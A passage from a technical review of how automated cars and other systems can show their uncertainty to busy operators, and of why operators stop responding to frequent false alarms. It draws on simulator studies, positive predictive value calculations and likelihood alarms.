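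This pattern makes sense if an uncertainty display mainly prepares drivers to steer and brake well, because drivers respond quickly to a loud takeover request with or without the display. When the warning is less compelling, as it was for the drivers in Hopkins's study who waited with their hands on the wheel, the display may also make them act sooner.

### Who benefits from more detail

In another simulator study in his doctoral thesis, Kunze gave drivers more detail about the uncertainty of individual functions. The results indicated that designers who add such detail should pay particular attention to drivers' workload.

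In the study by He and colleagues, the benefit of extra information depended on driving experience. With the traffic diagram, experienced drivers kept longer gaps than novices, even though they took more long looks at the word game. The researchers suggest that experienced drivers understood the diagram better and more quickly. Each combination of display and experience had only eight drivers, so this finding is tentative.

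A display can also give an early alert instead of continuous detail. In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025) studied an alert that told people to prepare before the takeover request arrived. (This is Lars Kunze, not Alexander Kunze, who designed the heartbeat display.) Sixty people took part online in simulated scenarios with varied traffic and distractions. With the early alert, they gave higher ratings for notice time, preparedness and the effectiveness of the alerts, and they better understood why the request came. Stress, fatigue and trust seemed to matter less with the alert, but it made switching from another task only modestly easier.

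These results are based largely on ratings, and people who feel prepared do not necessarily drive well. In the study by He and colleagues, drivers were more satisfied with the automation when they had the green bars alone than in either of the other conditions, but they were also least attentive to developing hazards. The online study suggests that people like and understand early alerts, but it adds little to the evidence that the alerts prevent crashes.

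### How far these results apply to real roads

The samples are so small that the size of any benefit is very uncertain. At the junction in Hopkins's study, the odds of taking over before the failure were about 40 times as high with the boxes as with the request, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3 to 534. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the benefits they detect. In a study the size of Kunze's, only a difference of at least 0.7 standard deviations is statistically significant, so a smaller true benefit will either go undetected or look larger than it is. Agreement between separate studies is therefore better evidence than the exact figure from any one of them.

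All 25 studies in the review by Kim and colleagues used simulators, where drivers know that a crash does no harm. In the study by He and colleagues, cars collided in 17 of 384 events, and they only overlapped on the screen for a moment. Drivers may be more willing to keep playing a word game in a simulator than at 60 miles an hour on a real road. This would affect every group, so it need not create a false advantage for the display, but it could change the size of the advantage. Drivers who are already frightened enough to watch the road have less to gain from a prompt to look up.

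The participants were also better prepared for failure than most car owners. Kunze's drivers practised for 30 to 40 minutes, with several emergency manoeuvres, and the researchers warned them that automated cars can fail. Hopkins taught her drivers the limits of the automation, tested them on it and let them experience both kinds of failure in a practice drive. This preparation may have made the control groups unusually alert, which would hide some of the benefit of a display. But it also taught the display groups exactly what their displays meant, which few people driving a newly rented car will know.

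Failures were also far more common than they would be on the road. Hopkins's drivers met two in each six-minute drive, or about 20 an hour, and Kunze's drivers met one in 20 minutes, or three an hour. Kunze and colleagues chose a single failure because repeated ones would be unrealistic, and they acknowledge that even this rate is too high. Drivers might check a display less if failures were rarer.

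Everyone in the heartbeat study drove the same route, with the worst conditions at or near the end. Because both groups had the same order, the order alone cannot explain why one had safer takeovers, but it matters more for comparisons within a group. Drivers with the display reported lower trust in thick fog, and some of that drop could reflect time spent in the car, although the control group's trust did not fall in the same way. The fixed order also means that the study tested only one pattern, in which a failure soon followed the display's highest reading. The only source of uncertainty was fog, which drivers can see for themselves.

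The most serious limitation is that the researchers made the displayed uncertainty accurate. Kunze and colleagues set the displayed heart rate directly from the visibility in the simulator, so no sensor could misjudge the fog. The displays used by He and colleagues were also completely reliable. Hopkins's boxes began to fall half a minute before the car veered off a straight road, although nothing outside the car had changed. A real controller with a fault like that may not detect it even one second ahead, in which case its display would stay full while the car left the lane. These experiments therefore show what drivers can do with accurate information about a controller's uncertainty, but not whether a real controller can supply it.

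## How should uncertainty be shown to someone busy with another task?

A display on the instrument panel is useful only while the driver is looking at it, which is why the heartbeat display took so much effort to follow.

Designers have tried moving the uncertainty signal to the edge of the driver's vision, sending it through the seat, a belt or the controls, and placing it beside the film the driver is watching. Some have blanked the film.

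### A light strip and a vibrating seat

In another experiment for his thesis, Kunze compared the heartbeat display with signals that drivers could notice without looking straight at them. A strip of lights ran along the top of the centre console, just above a tablet where drivers did a visual search task. The strip stayed dark while the car's uncertainty was low. As uncertainty rose, the lit section grew longer and turned red, and at the highest level it also pulsed. The seat vibrated when uncertainty rose to a high level.

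Each of the 24 participants drove once with each display, and half started with the heartbeat display. Both drives ended with a stopped vehicle ahead and a takeover request seven seconds before the car would have hit it.

| Measure (average) | Heartbeat on the instrument panel | Light strip and vibrating seat |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the road at the highest uncertainty | 32% | 45% |
| Gaze on the display at the highest uncertainty | 7.6% | 1.1% |
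| Mental demand (seven-point scale) | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Effort (seven-point scale) | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Takeover time | 1.99 s | 1.25 s |
| Minimum time-to-collision | 2.50 s | 3.50 s |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in takeover time (p = 0.086). The extra second of time-to-collision has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. The interval for takeover time runs from 0.1 seconds slower to 1.6 seconds faster with the strip and seat.

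If drivers really did take control three-quarters of a second sooner, that could explain most of the gain in safety. At 70 miles an hour, it gives them 23 metres more room, which adds at least 0.75 seconds to the time-to-collision. They did not swerve any more gently, whereas drivers in Kunze and colleagues' study swerved more gently with the heartbeat display than with no display. The strip and seat may therefore have helped mainly by getting people to act earlier.

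Drivers also noticed changes sooner with the strip and seat. When uncertainty first rose from its lowest level, they looked at the road after 2.6 seconds on average, compared with 7.8 seconds with the heartbeat. One participant said they could count on noticing the light come on, but had to keep checking the number because they might miss a change. Twenty of the 24 participants preferred the strip and seat. Drivers made fewer glances with it when the car was confident, but they did not solve more search tasks.

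The strip was closer to the tablet than the heartbeat was, used colour instead of a number, and came with vibration, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference. Kunze accepts that a panel display with the same simple signs would probably have scored better with users. A number placed just above the tablet might also have done well. To find out, researchers would have to change one feature at a time and measure takeovers each time.

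### Which signals people read as urgent

Before building the strip, Kunze, Marshall and colleagues tested how it should show uncertainty, in *Evaluation of Variables for the Communication of Uncertainties Using Peripheral Awareness Displays* (2018). They had 25 people in a simulator look at a tablet while a light strip above it changed in brightness, colour, size, position, speed of movement or pulse rate, with four levels of each. Participants rated how well each light matched each level, how logical it was as a sign of uncertainty, and how much it interrupted them.

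People were best at telling the levels apart when the light changed position, but they rated position the least logical signal, at 3.5 out of 7. Colour, which ran from blue to red, scored 5.3 for logic and was the least annoying. Pulsing scored almost as well for logic but was by far the most annoying, so Kunze used animation only for high uncertainty. People could barely distinguish the middle levels of brightness.

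The same participants also felt eight vibration patterns in the seat and rated whether each one meant that the car was struggling more or less than before. On average, they took every pattern to mean that it was struggling more. Even a vibration that faded away scored 4.9 out of 7 for "struggling more" and 3.0 for "struggling less". Vibration can therefore prompt a driver to look back at the road, but it is a poor way to signal that they can go back to reading, which a light can do by going out.

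Colour also did best when the researchers drew the uncertainty over the road itself. In Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), *Augmented reality displays for communicating uncertainty information in automated driving*, 46 people sorted 11 kinds of visual change by urgency and rated how much they liked them. They sorted four of the 11, including sharpness and colour saturation, in the opposite direction from earlier research on maps. A mapmaker might blur uncertain data because readers should give it less weight, whereas a driver should look harder when the car is uncertain.

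The participants sorted the signals by urgency because people in a pilot study had found the word "uncertainty" ambiguous. The results are a good guide to which signals look urgent, but they don't show whether a driver could tell from a colour that the car was 95% confident rather than 60%.

### How many levels a driver can use

People found the ends of each scale much easier to recognise than the middle. In the light-strip test, participants rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each light belonged to each level. For the third of the four colours, the correct level scored only 0.6 points higher than the nearest wrong one.

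The strip in Kunze's first design had four lit levels. Most of the five interface experts he showed it to thought the lowest level was unnecessary, and one suggested leaving the strip dark when uncertainty was very low. He removed the lowest level, leaving three lit levels and an unlit state.

A driver has little use for more levels of uncertainty than there are actions to choose from. While the car drives, they can carry on reading, glance up now and then, watch the road continuously, or take the wheel. With the figures used earlier in this report, a glance is worthwhile above a 0.1% chance of failure and a takeover above about 2%. The driver should therefore respond differently to 1% and 3%, but take over at both 4% and 6%. Placing the boundaries between levels where the best action changes matters more than the number of levels.

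More levels also mean more interruptions if the display marks every step. Suppose fog thickens from clear air to its worst five times in an hour, and the seat vibrates at each step up. The seat will vibrate five times if the display has two levels and 30 times if it has seven.

The best argument for more levels is that they show a trend. Hopkins's drivers could see things getting worse as the boxes emptied one by one. With only two levels, they would have seen one change and not known whether another was coming. However, none of these experiments tested how the number of levels affects the way drivers take over, so three or four levels is a sensible design choice that hasn't been shown to be the best.

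### Sound and vibration

A driver can hear a tone or feel a vibration while looking at something else. In *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving*, Peintner and colleagues (2023) tested 34 people in a virtual-reality simulator. They presented confidence information through a visual display, sound or vibration, and compared each with no information. Sound and vibration improved the user experience, trust in the automation and the feeling of safety. When participants had confidence information, they also did less of their other task in critical situations.

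A designer would hope for this drop in attention to the other task in a critical situation. The higher trust is harder to interpret, because the car most needed watching at those moments. Drivers may have trusted it more because they expected a warning if something went wrong. That would be reasonable if the display always worked, but risky if the car could fail without warning.

In research on partly automated cars, NHTSA found that the most effective ways of handing control back to the driver included a nonvisual signal. But the research tested takeover requests, which are rare and brief. A sound that works very well for a request could be unbearable if it played continuously to show the car's confidence.

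Drivers still have to look at the instrument panel if the useful information stays there, even when sound and vibration are added. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested a display of the automation's limits with 40 drivers aged 39 to 65 over three weeks. As a limit approached, a cloud on the panel grew and turned from yellow to red, with an icon and a short text. Descending notes and steering-wheel jerks came only when the automation handed back control. Other drivers had a basic panel that showed whether the automation was on.

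Drivers with the fuller display looked more at the panel before sharp bends and before stretches with no lane markings. They also reported a higher workload (21.6 out of 60, compared with 16.2). After the automation stopped, they controlled the car better only in fog, averaging about 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the other drivers. In the bends, they had 20 seconds' notice and learned more about what the automation could not do, but steered no better.

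Fog was also one of the situations in which drivers did not glance at the panel more often with the fuller display. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that these drivers saw the coloured cloud from the corner of their eye without reading the text. This would fit Kunze's results with the light strip, but they did not test the cloud without the text. The drivers also had no tablet or film to distract them, since they had to watch the road throughout.

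### Vibration that points to the danger

A light strip can make a driver look up but cannot show them where to look. Driessen (2019), in *Feeling Uncertain*, worked with Matti Krüger and others on a belt that can. Its 16 motors vibrated in the direction of nearby vehicles, and more strongly as the time-to-collision fell. When the system detected a vehicle but could not determine its lane, the vibration swept back and forth across the possible directions.

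Fourteen people wore the belt while driving manually at about 120 kilometres an hour in simulated fog, where they could see only 33 metres, or one second, ahead. In a foggy tunnel, the system could not identify the lane of any vehicle beyond that distance. When it gave no signal until it had identified the lane, drivers' minimum time-to-collision as they caught up with slower vehicles averaged 1.24 seconds. With the sweeping signal, the average was 2.59 seconds. On a foggy road where the system could always identify the lane, it was 3.9 seconds.

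This is good evidence that a system should share vague information instead of waiting until it is certain. It is weaker evidence for showing the uncertainty itself, because the sweeping signal also gave drivers several seconds' more notice that a vehicle was there. A plain buzz at the front of the belt might have helped just as much. One participant could not tell whether the belt was signalling uncertainty or was just hard to understand, while another found the signal very intuitive.

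When a vehicle came up from behind in the foggy tunnel, drivers whose belt gave the sweeping signal looked at their mirrors more. They rated its usefulness 1.37 in fog, on a scale from −2 to 2, but only 0.16 in rain, when they could see the traffic for themselves. Drivers may therefore have little patience with an uncertain system when they already know what is around them. Driessen's participants had no other task, so the study didn't test people absorbed in a film, who don't know what is around them even in clear weather.

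### Feeling the controller's confidence

When an operator's hands are on the controls, a controller can show its confidence by how firmly it guides them. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, built such a system for a robot arm that puts a peg into a hole. The operator moves a handheld device, and the computer pulls it towards the planned path. The robot follows a weighted average of the two:

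command = α × machine input + (1 − α) × human input,

where α is 1 minus the probability that the machine will fail. As failure becomes more likely, the operator gains control and the pull weakens. Its stiffness falls from 75 newtons per metre when α is 1 to 10 when α is 0. If the operator's hand is two centimetres off the path, the pull is 1.5 newtons at full confidence, 0.85 at 50% and 0.2 at zero.

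The operator has nothing to read and can correct the robot at any time without a separate takeover. The robot resists corrections less when it is less likely to be right. With the operator's help, it tolerated errors in the hole's expected position more than five times as large as it could manage alone. But the operator also had a camera view of the real hole, which the robot lacked. The comparison therefore shows that adding a person helped, but not whether feeling the robot's confidence did.

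Near the point of failure, control also flickered rapidly between the person and the machine when their commands conflicted, and Owan and colleagues had to smooth the changes in α. Their formula for several independent failures seems to be wrong if any one of them would spoil the task. It subtracts the product of the failure probabilities from 1, so two separate 50% risks give the machine 75% of the control, although the chance that neither failure happens is only 25%.

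In a car, this approach would suit a driver who keeps their hands on the wheel but wouldn't help one who is holding a book.

### Interrupting the film

Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, showed uncertainty where the driver was already looking. In their simulator, 215 people watched one-minute documentaries overlaid on the view of the road during a 14-minute drive. The researchers made the drive from footage of real streets and based the displayed uncertainty on ratings by 18 experts.

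One group saw only the documentaries. A second also had bars on either side of the picture, which grew and turned from green to red as uncertainty rose. For a third group, the words "check environment" replaced the picture whenever uncertainty passed a threshold, though the sound continued. The fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions. Eye-tracking data from 209 participants gave these averages:

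| Group | Gaze on the video area, whole drive | Gaze on the video area, excluding periods of high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

People with the bars alone looked at the video for 39 seconds longer than those with no display, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.64, 95% CI from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more). Gerber and colleagues nevertheless describe the bars alone as having negative effects, based partly on gaze heatmaps in which the group with the bars seemed slow to notice a pedestrian about to cross. The heatmaps are a reason to test the bars again, but the gaze times do not show that the bars made people less attentive.

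The gaze times also give little support to the claim that the bars made interruptions work better. People given both bars and interruptions looked at the video for 22 seconds less than people given interruptions alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.90).

The effect of the interruptions is much clearer. They reduced the time people spent looking at the video by 97 seconds, and 78 of those seconds came from periods when the picture was visible to everyone. After the picture came back, people kept looking up at the road unprompted, in a rhythm that Gerber and colleagues call monitoring echoes. The interruptions may have reminded them that they were still responsible for taking over.

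Looking up more did not clearly help participants notice more. They had to press a button whenever they saw a green sign with a white X beside the road, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many they spotted. Nobody had to take over, so the study cannot show whether interruptions make takeovers faster or safer. Also, because the video was partly transparent, the eye tracker could not distinguish watching it from looking at the road behind it.

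Participants did not seem to mind the interruptions. The groups gave the system similar usability scores and remembered about as much of the documentaries. But people might resent a blank screen more when they are absorbed in a film than when they are watching a short one chosen by a researcher.

### A suggestion or a command

Gerber and colleagues call the bars alone a "suggestion" to check the road and the interruption an enforced command. The interruption makes the driver stop watching the film, but it isn't a takeover request, so a driver who looks up and sees that the road is clear can leave the car in control.

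Interrupting the film also shows uncertainty, but with only two levels. When the film disappears, the driver learns that the car's confidence has fallen below some threshold, but not how far. The designer sets that threshold for all drivers, whereas drivers who see the bars can each decide what level of uncertainty is worth a look.

There are good reasons to let the designer decide when to interrupt the driver. Someone absorbed in a film may judge badly when to stop watching, and having to judge takes attention away from both the film and the road. The designer can also use failure rates from thousands of journeys that no single driver has seen. But if the designer sets the uncertainty threshold too low, the screen will go blank constantly, and drivers can't ignore that as they can a coloured bar.

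A car can blank only the screens it controls. Gerber's participants had no phone or paperback to use instead, but if interruptions became annoying, some drivers would probably watch films on their phones, where the car could neither stop the film nor show its uncertainty beside it. They would still feel a vibrating seat, but they could ignore it.

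## Why do operators stop responding to low-confidence warnings?

A driver who ignores a vibrating seat may have learned from experience that the warning usually isn't followed by a failure, and may well be right. When a controller rarely fails, this is true of most warnings, even if the warning system is quite accurate.

### Why most warnings are false

Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that a real problem follows, depends on three rates. Let b be the share of intervals in which the controller fails, h the share of failures that set off a warning, and f the share of uneventful intervals that set one off anyway. Then

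PPV = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

Suppose a car's automation fails in 1% of intervals. The warning system detects 90% of these failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other intervals. Over 10,000 intervals, the automation fails 100 times, and the system gives 90 correct warnings and 495 false alarms in the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 warnings, or about 15%, come before a failure.

This system is right in about 95% of all intervals, and when it gives no warning, the chance of a failure is only about one in 940. An engineer could accurately call it 95% reliable even though most of the warnings a driver sees are false.

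The problem gets worse as the controller gets better, if the warning system stays the same:

| Intervals with a failure | Warnings that a failure follows | False warnings for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 1 |
| 1% | 15% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 56 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 560 |

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence display can give many warnings that no failure follows. If the display reads "15% likely to fail" at each warning, no failure follows about 85% of the time. If the warnings are independent, 44% of drivers will see no failure after any of their first five warnings, and 20% will see none after their first ten. Those drivers can't easily tell a correct 15% from a broken display.

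### Sixteen possible lane drifts

*An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues, 2016) is the most direct test of how drivers respond to such warnings. Thirty-four volunteers took a 32-minute motorway drive in a moving simulator, with 16 stretches on which the car might drift out of its lane. A notification told drivers that the system's confidence was reduced, meaning it was performing below its best but well enough to stay on. Drivers had to be especially vigilant but did not have to take control.

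The researchers varied how often a failure followed a notification, whether the car drifted towards a busy lane or a wide shoulder, and whether drivers could see why it was drifting. Each factor had two levels, and each driver experienced only one combination.

Drivers took over pre-emptively least often when the notifications were often false and the cause of the drift was hidden. Some drivers in these conditions also responded later. Drivers made fewer late responses when every notification came before a real need to take over. Tijerina and colleagues discuss the results as a possible cry-wolf effect.

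Hiding the cause of a warning plausibly affects how drivers respond to it. Drivers who can see a problem with the road can check the warning against it, and may find even a false one reasonable. If they see nothing wrong, they can only judge the warning by how accurate earlier ones were.

The fall in pre-emptive takeovers is not bad in itself, since many of them would have been needless. Late responses are more worrying, as is the fact that the pattern was the same whichever way the car drifted. A driver should be more willing to act on a doubtful warning beside busy traffic than beside an empty shoulder.

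But the study had eight groups, with only about four drivers in each. Even with both directions of drift combined, the finding about false notifications with a hidden cause is based on eight or nine people. One unusually slow driver could have changed the result, and a real effect of drift direction could easily have gone undetected. The study gives good reason to expect a cry-wolf effect from confidence displays, but it doesn't reliably show how large that effect would be.

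Drivers found the notifications useful and acceptable in every condition, so a carmaker that only asked customers whether they liked the warnings would not find out that some had begun to respond late.

### False alarms and misses

False alarms mainly reduce compliance, meaning that operators respond less to warnings because they learn that a warning often means nothing. Misses mainly reduce reliance, since operators can no longer assume they are safe when there is no warning. Making a given warning system less sensitive to avoid false alarms causes more misses, so operators may take each warning more seriously but also have to check more often between warnings.

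In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) studied alarms that missed some failures but never gave a false alarm. They had 65 students keep a cursor on a target, manage fuel tanks and watch four engine gauges for 30 minutes. Four groups had a gauge alarm that missed between 6% and 31% of the failures, and a fifth group had no alarm.

All the alarms helped. People without one detected 73% of the failures, while people and alarms together detected 91% to 96%. But people with the worst alarm gradually looked at the gauges more while it was silent, until they were watching them about as much as people with no alarm. When the alarm sounded, the groups did not differ clearly in how much they looked at the gauges, as the distinction between reliance and compliance would predict.

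Better alarms may also have made people worse at catching the failures that the alarms missed. *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (2012), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that people with the worst alarm caught 75% of these failures and people with the best caught 51%. The differences between the groups were not significant, and the best alarm missed only three failures per person, so the 51% figure is very uncertain.

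Onnasch and colleagues also cite a review of 22 studies, which found that alarms and similar aids did more harm than good when they were less than about 70% reliable. We can infer little from this figure about how many false warnings people will tolerate, because a highly reliable system can still give mostly false warnings. The system in the example above is 95% reliable, but only 15% of its warnings are true.

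### Pilots with more false alarms

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, varied the ratio of false alarms to misses across two experiments with 12 student pilots each. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target while a second display warned them of aircraft that might come too close. The warning system was wrong about 20 times in 80 in both experiments. In the first, half the errors were false alarms and half were misses. In the second, there were four false alarms for every miss.

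The pilots with more false alarms responded about a second later in some conditions, including when the joystick task was easy. The overall difference in response time (8.9 versus 9.5 seconds) was not significant. With a plain on-off alert, these pilots responded faster to true alerts, which the researchers used as one measure of compliance.

Although these pilots responded later, they performed better. Their tracking error was 11% lower, probably because they could rely on the alert to catch most conflicts and needed to watch the traffic less. They were also much better at telling real conflicts from harmless ones. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that responding later gave them more time to see how a conflict was developing, but say this doesn't fully explain the size of the improvement.

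However, the experiments were a mild test of the cry-wolf effect. About half of the aircraft were on course to come too close, so the share of alarms that were correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV) stayed high, falling only from 78% to about 70%. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about systems with a PPV well below 50%, since more false alarms might make the cry-wolf effect much larger.

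### Do people match their responses to the odds?

Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, tested a much wider range of PPVs, from 10% to 90%. Their 56 participants ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm checked containers of the finished product. When the alarm flagged a container as faulty, participants could repair it or ignore the alarm, but they could not check the container. In all five groups, the alarm detected 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The PPVs differed only because the share of faulty containers differed between groups.

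When 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, people responded to more than nine in ten. When fewer were true, their response rate roughly matched the share they believed were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. Someone who thinks 30% of the alarms are true responds to about 30% of them.

Matching is usually a poor strategy. Participants won two points for a right decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one, so they should have responded to every alarm when more than half were true, and to none when fewer than half were. At a PPV of 30%, ignoring every alarm gives the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 58% for matching. People in the groups with the least reliable alarms therefore responded more often than was best for their scores.

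On the road, where missing a failure is much worse than a needless takeover, the same habit would make drivers respond far too rarely. In the 15% PPV example, a driver who matched their response rate to the PPV would respond to only about 14 of the 90 failures the system warned of. With the earlier penalties of 1 for a needless takeover and 50 for a missed failure, the average penalty per warning would be 6.6, compared with 0.85 for taking over every time.

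It isn't certain that drivers would stop responding to low-confidence warnings. Wiczorek and Manzey's response rates are group averages. An average of 30% could mean that everyone responds to about 30% of alarms, or that a minority responds to every alarm and the rest to none. When a missed warning could kill them, drivers may also respond more often than plant operators.

Participants' beliefs about the alarms' accuracy directly predicted their responses, but their trust in the alarms did not explain the response rates. They trusted the alarms least when half were true, perhaps because these were the hardest to predict, and somewhat more when only 10% were true. An operator may therefore stop responding without any general loss of trust, just because they have worked out that most alarms are false and have other things to do.

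### Wrong information with a real request

A warning can also become less effective when the information given with it is wrong. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023), 30 people rode in a simulated automated car with a small robot that described events on the road and asked them to take over. Everything the robot said was accurate for half of the drivers, while one statement in three was wrong for the other half.

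Drivers with the inaccurate robot took over after 2.45 seconds on average, compared with 1.54 seconds for the others. At 30 metres a second, a car travels about 27 metres in that extra time. Taylor and colleagues suggest that drivers in the slower group checked the road themselves before acting, though the study did not track eye movements. The groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly.

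The robot gave all its information at once on the first drive. On the second, it gave the reasons only if the driver asked. Drivers with the inaccurate robot refused significantly more requests than drivers with the other robot, but only on the second drive. The order was always the same, so they may have refused more often because they had heard more wrong statements by then. Refusals were rare with either robot, at nine out of 240 requests, and a refusal did no harm because the simulated car then avoided the obstacle by itself.

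The study suggests that drivers respond more slowly even to a necessary takeover request when they have reason to doubt the information that comes with it. It does not show how they respond when most requests are unnecessary, because the false information was about the situation, not about whether the driver needed to take over.

### Air traffic control

The best evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers at work. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined records of 495 alerts warning them that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates from 28% to 58%.

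*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper based on 497 alerts from five facilities, found that those with more false alerts also had more alerts that controllers did not respond to. But it found no evidence that controllers there were ignoring true alerts or responding to them late. Instead, controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Facilities with a higher rate of false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

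Unlike a driver reading a book, these operators were already watching the traffic and could check an alert against the radar picture. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they relied on the alerts more and complied with them less. This suggests, as did the finding about hidden causes in Tijerina's study, that false alarms do less harm when people can see for themselves what a warning is about.

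A comparison between five facilities can't rule out a modest effect. Also, more than half of the alerts were true, so the comparison provides little evidence about a warning that is wrong 85% of the time.

Other air traffic alerts have been less useful. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route were nuisances. They based this on how long the alerts lasted and on whether and when anyone responded. Because they treated a lack of response as evidence that an alert was a nuisance, their estimate can't show whether people were neglecting alerts that mattered. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that most alerts got no response, but also that many were very brief. Air traffic controllers may not respond because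 they have already dealt with the problem or because it has gone away.

The most extreme case is a system in West Africa that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. According to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of them false, a PPV of 0.6%. This was partly because the system combined aircraft positions from different sensors incorrectly. It would be understandable but dangerous for controllers to get into the habit of ignoring these alerts. Responding to all of them is worthwhile if missing a real conflict is more than about 157 times as bad as responding to a false one, and a mid-air collision is surely more than 157 times as bad as an unnecessary radar check.

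Poor alerts can also lead operators to ignore good ones. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* suggests that if a system's false conflict alerts sound the same as its other alarms, staff might come to disregard its alerts in general. Drivers might likewise disregard takeover requests if a car used the same chime for those and for low confidence.

### What happens after weeks of use

A cry-wolf effect should grow with experience, but most of these experiments lasted no more than an hour or two. Onnasch and colleagues point out that people may be able to compensate for a poor alarm for 30 minutes but not much longer.

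Most studies that follow people for several days have not measured whether they stop responding to low-confidence warnings. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch two eight-minute videos of city driving a day for three days, as if commuting in an automated car. Coloured overlays marked the vehicles, people and signs that a vision system had detected, and icons showed whether the system predicted that pedestrians would cross. The system made real mistakes, which viewers could see.

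Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third. People also felt safer, but their mental workload and situation awareness did not change significantly. Everyone saw the overlays, so the rise may have come from getting used to the rides rather than from the overlays.

It is also unclear whether the rise in trust is desirable. Viewers saw the system make mistakes on ride after ride but were never harmed. They may have learned how well the car performed, or they may have learned that signs of uncertainty don't matter, as people do after many false alarms. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether people still intervened when necessary, but the study was about cars that never need a driver to take over, so viewers could not intervene.

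*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), by Colley, Jansen and colleagues, followed 74 people for three days. Participants rated displays of what an automated car had detected and planned, and for some of them a computer kept adjusting the design to suit their ratings. This improved ratings of trust, perceived safety and cognitive load, among others. The study did not measure intervention. Optimising a display for ratings like these could make it less useful as a warning if people prefer a display that rarely disturbs them.

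A three-day study would be too short to show whether drivers still respond to true warnings. Suppose a commuter gets one low-confidence warning on each journey and 2% of the warnings are true. Over six journeys in three days, the commuter would have about an 11% chance of encountering at least one real failure. Researchers would need to follow many drivers for months, or make failures unrealistically common.

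### When it is reasonable to ignore a warning

An operator may be right to respond to fewer warnings. Under the earlier threshold of about 2%, a driver should take over at every warning if 15% of warnings are followed by a failure, even though most of those takeovers will be needless. If only 1.8% are, leaving the car in control is slightly better. Looking up takes so little effort that it is worthwhile in both cases, and even at 0.2%.

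A driver who stops taking over in response to low-confidence warnings but still looks up may have adjusted sensibly, while one who no longer looks up is probably neglecting a useful warning. Researchers can't distinguish between these two drivers if they record only takeovers.

People may also give up on warnings too soon. Suppose a driver starts by treating every share of true warnings from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n false warnings in a row, the chance that the next one is true is 1/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. After ten, it is still 8%, four times the threshold for taking over. It drops below the threshold only after about 50. If 15% of warnings are really true, a run of 50 false ones will happen only about once in 4,000 tries, so a driver who gives up after ten has almost certainly given up too early.

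That calculation works only if the driver finds out which warnings were false. A driver who has taken over at 50 warnings in a row may count them all as false, although about eight of the takeovers probably prevented a failure. The car could correct this impression by recording what it would have done and telling the driver afterwards, at least when its records show whether the takeover was needed.

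Drivers may also give needless interruptions more weight than engineers do, because they experience every one, while most will never experience the crash that a warning is meant to prevent.

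## Does grading alarms by likelihood keep operators responding?

Operators who get likelihood alarms usually respond to the warnings most likely to be true and ignore many of the others. These alarms have at least two levels of warning, such as "possible failure" and "likely failure", while a binary alarm either sounds or stays silent. In experiments, likelihood alarms have mostly reduced needless responses, and there is weaker evidence that they help people catch more failures.

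### Two thresholds on one score

Many alarm systems reduce sensor data to a score that rises as a problem becomes more likely, and sound when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the score averages 0 in uneventful intervals and 2.93 when the controller is failing, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A threshold of 1.64 then gives the same detection and false-alarm rates as in the earlier example, so in 1,000 intervals with 10 failures, the operator gets 9 true warnings and about 50 false ones.

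To turn this into a likelihood alarm, a designer keeps the threshold and adds a higher one, here at 2.57:

| Stage | Score | Failures | Uneventful intervals | Share with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Above 2.57 | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| Possible | 1.64 to 2.57 | 3 | 45 | 6% |
| No warning | Below 1.64 | 1 | 940 | 0.1% |

Adding a warning stage to a binary alarm doesn't change the sensors, the score or the total number of warnings. The extra stage gives the operator some information about how far the score has passed the threshold, which a binary alarm doesn't show.

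### When the extra stage is useful

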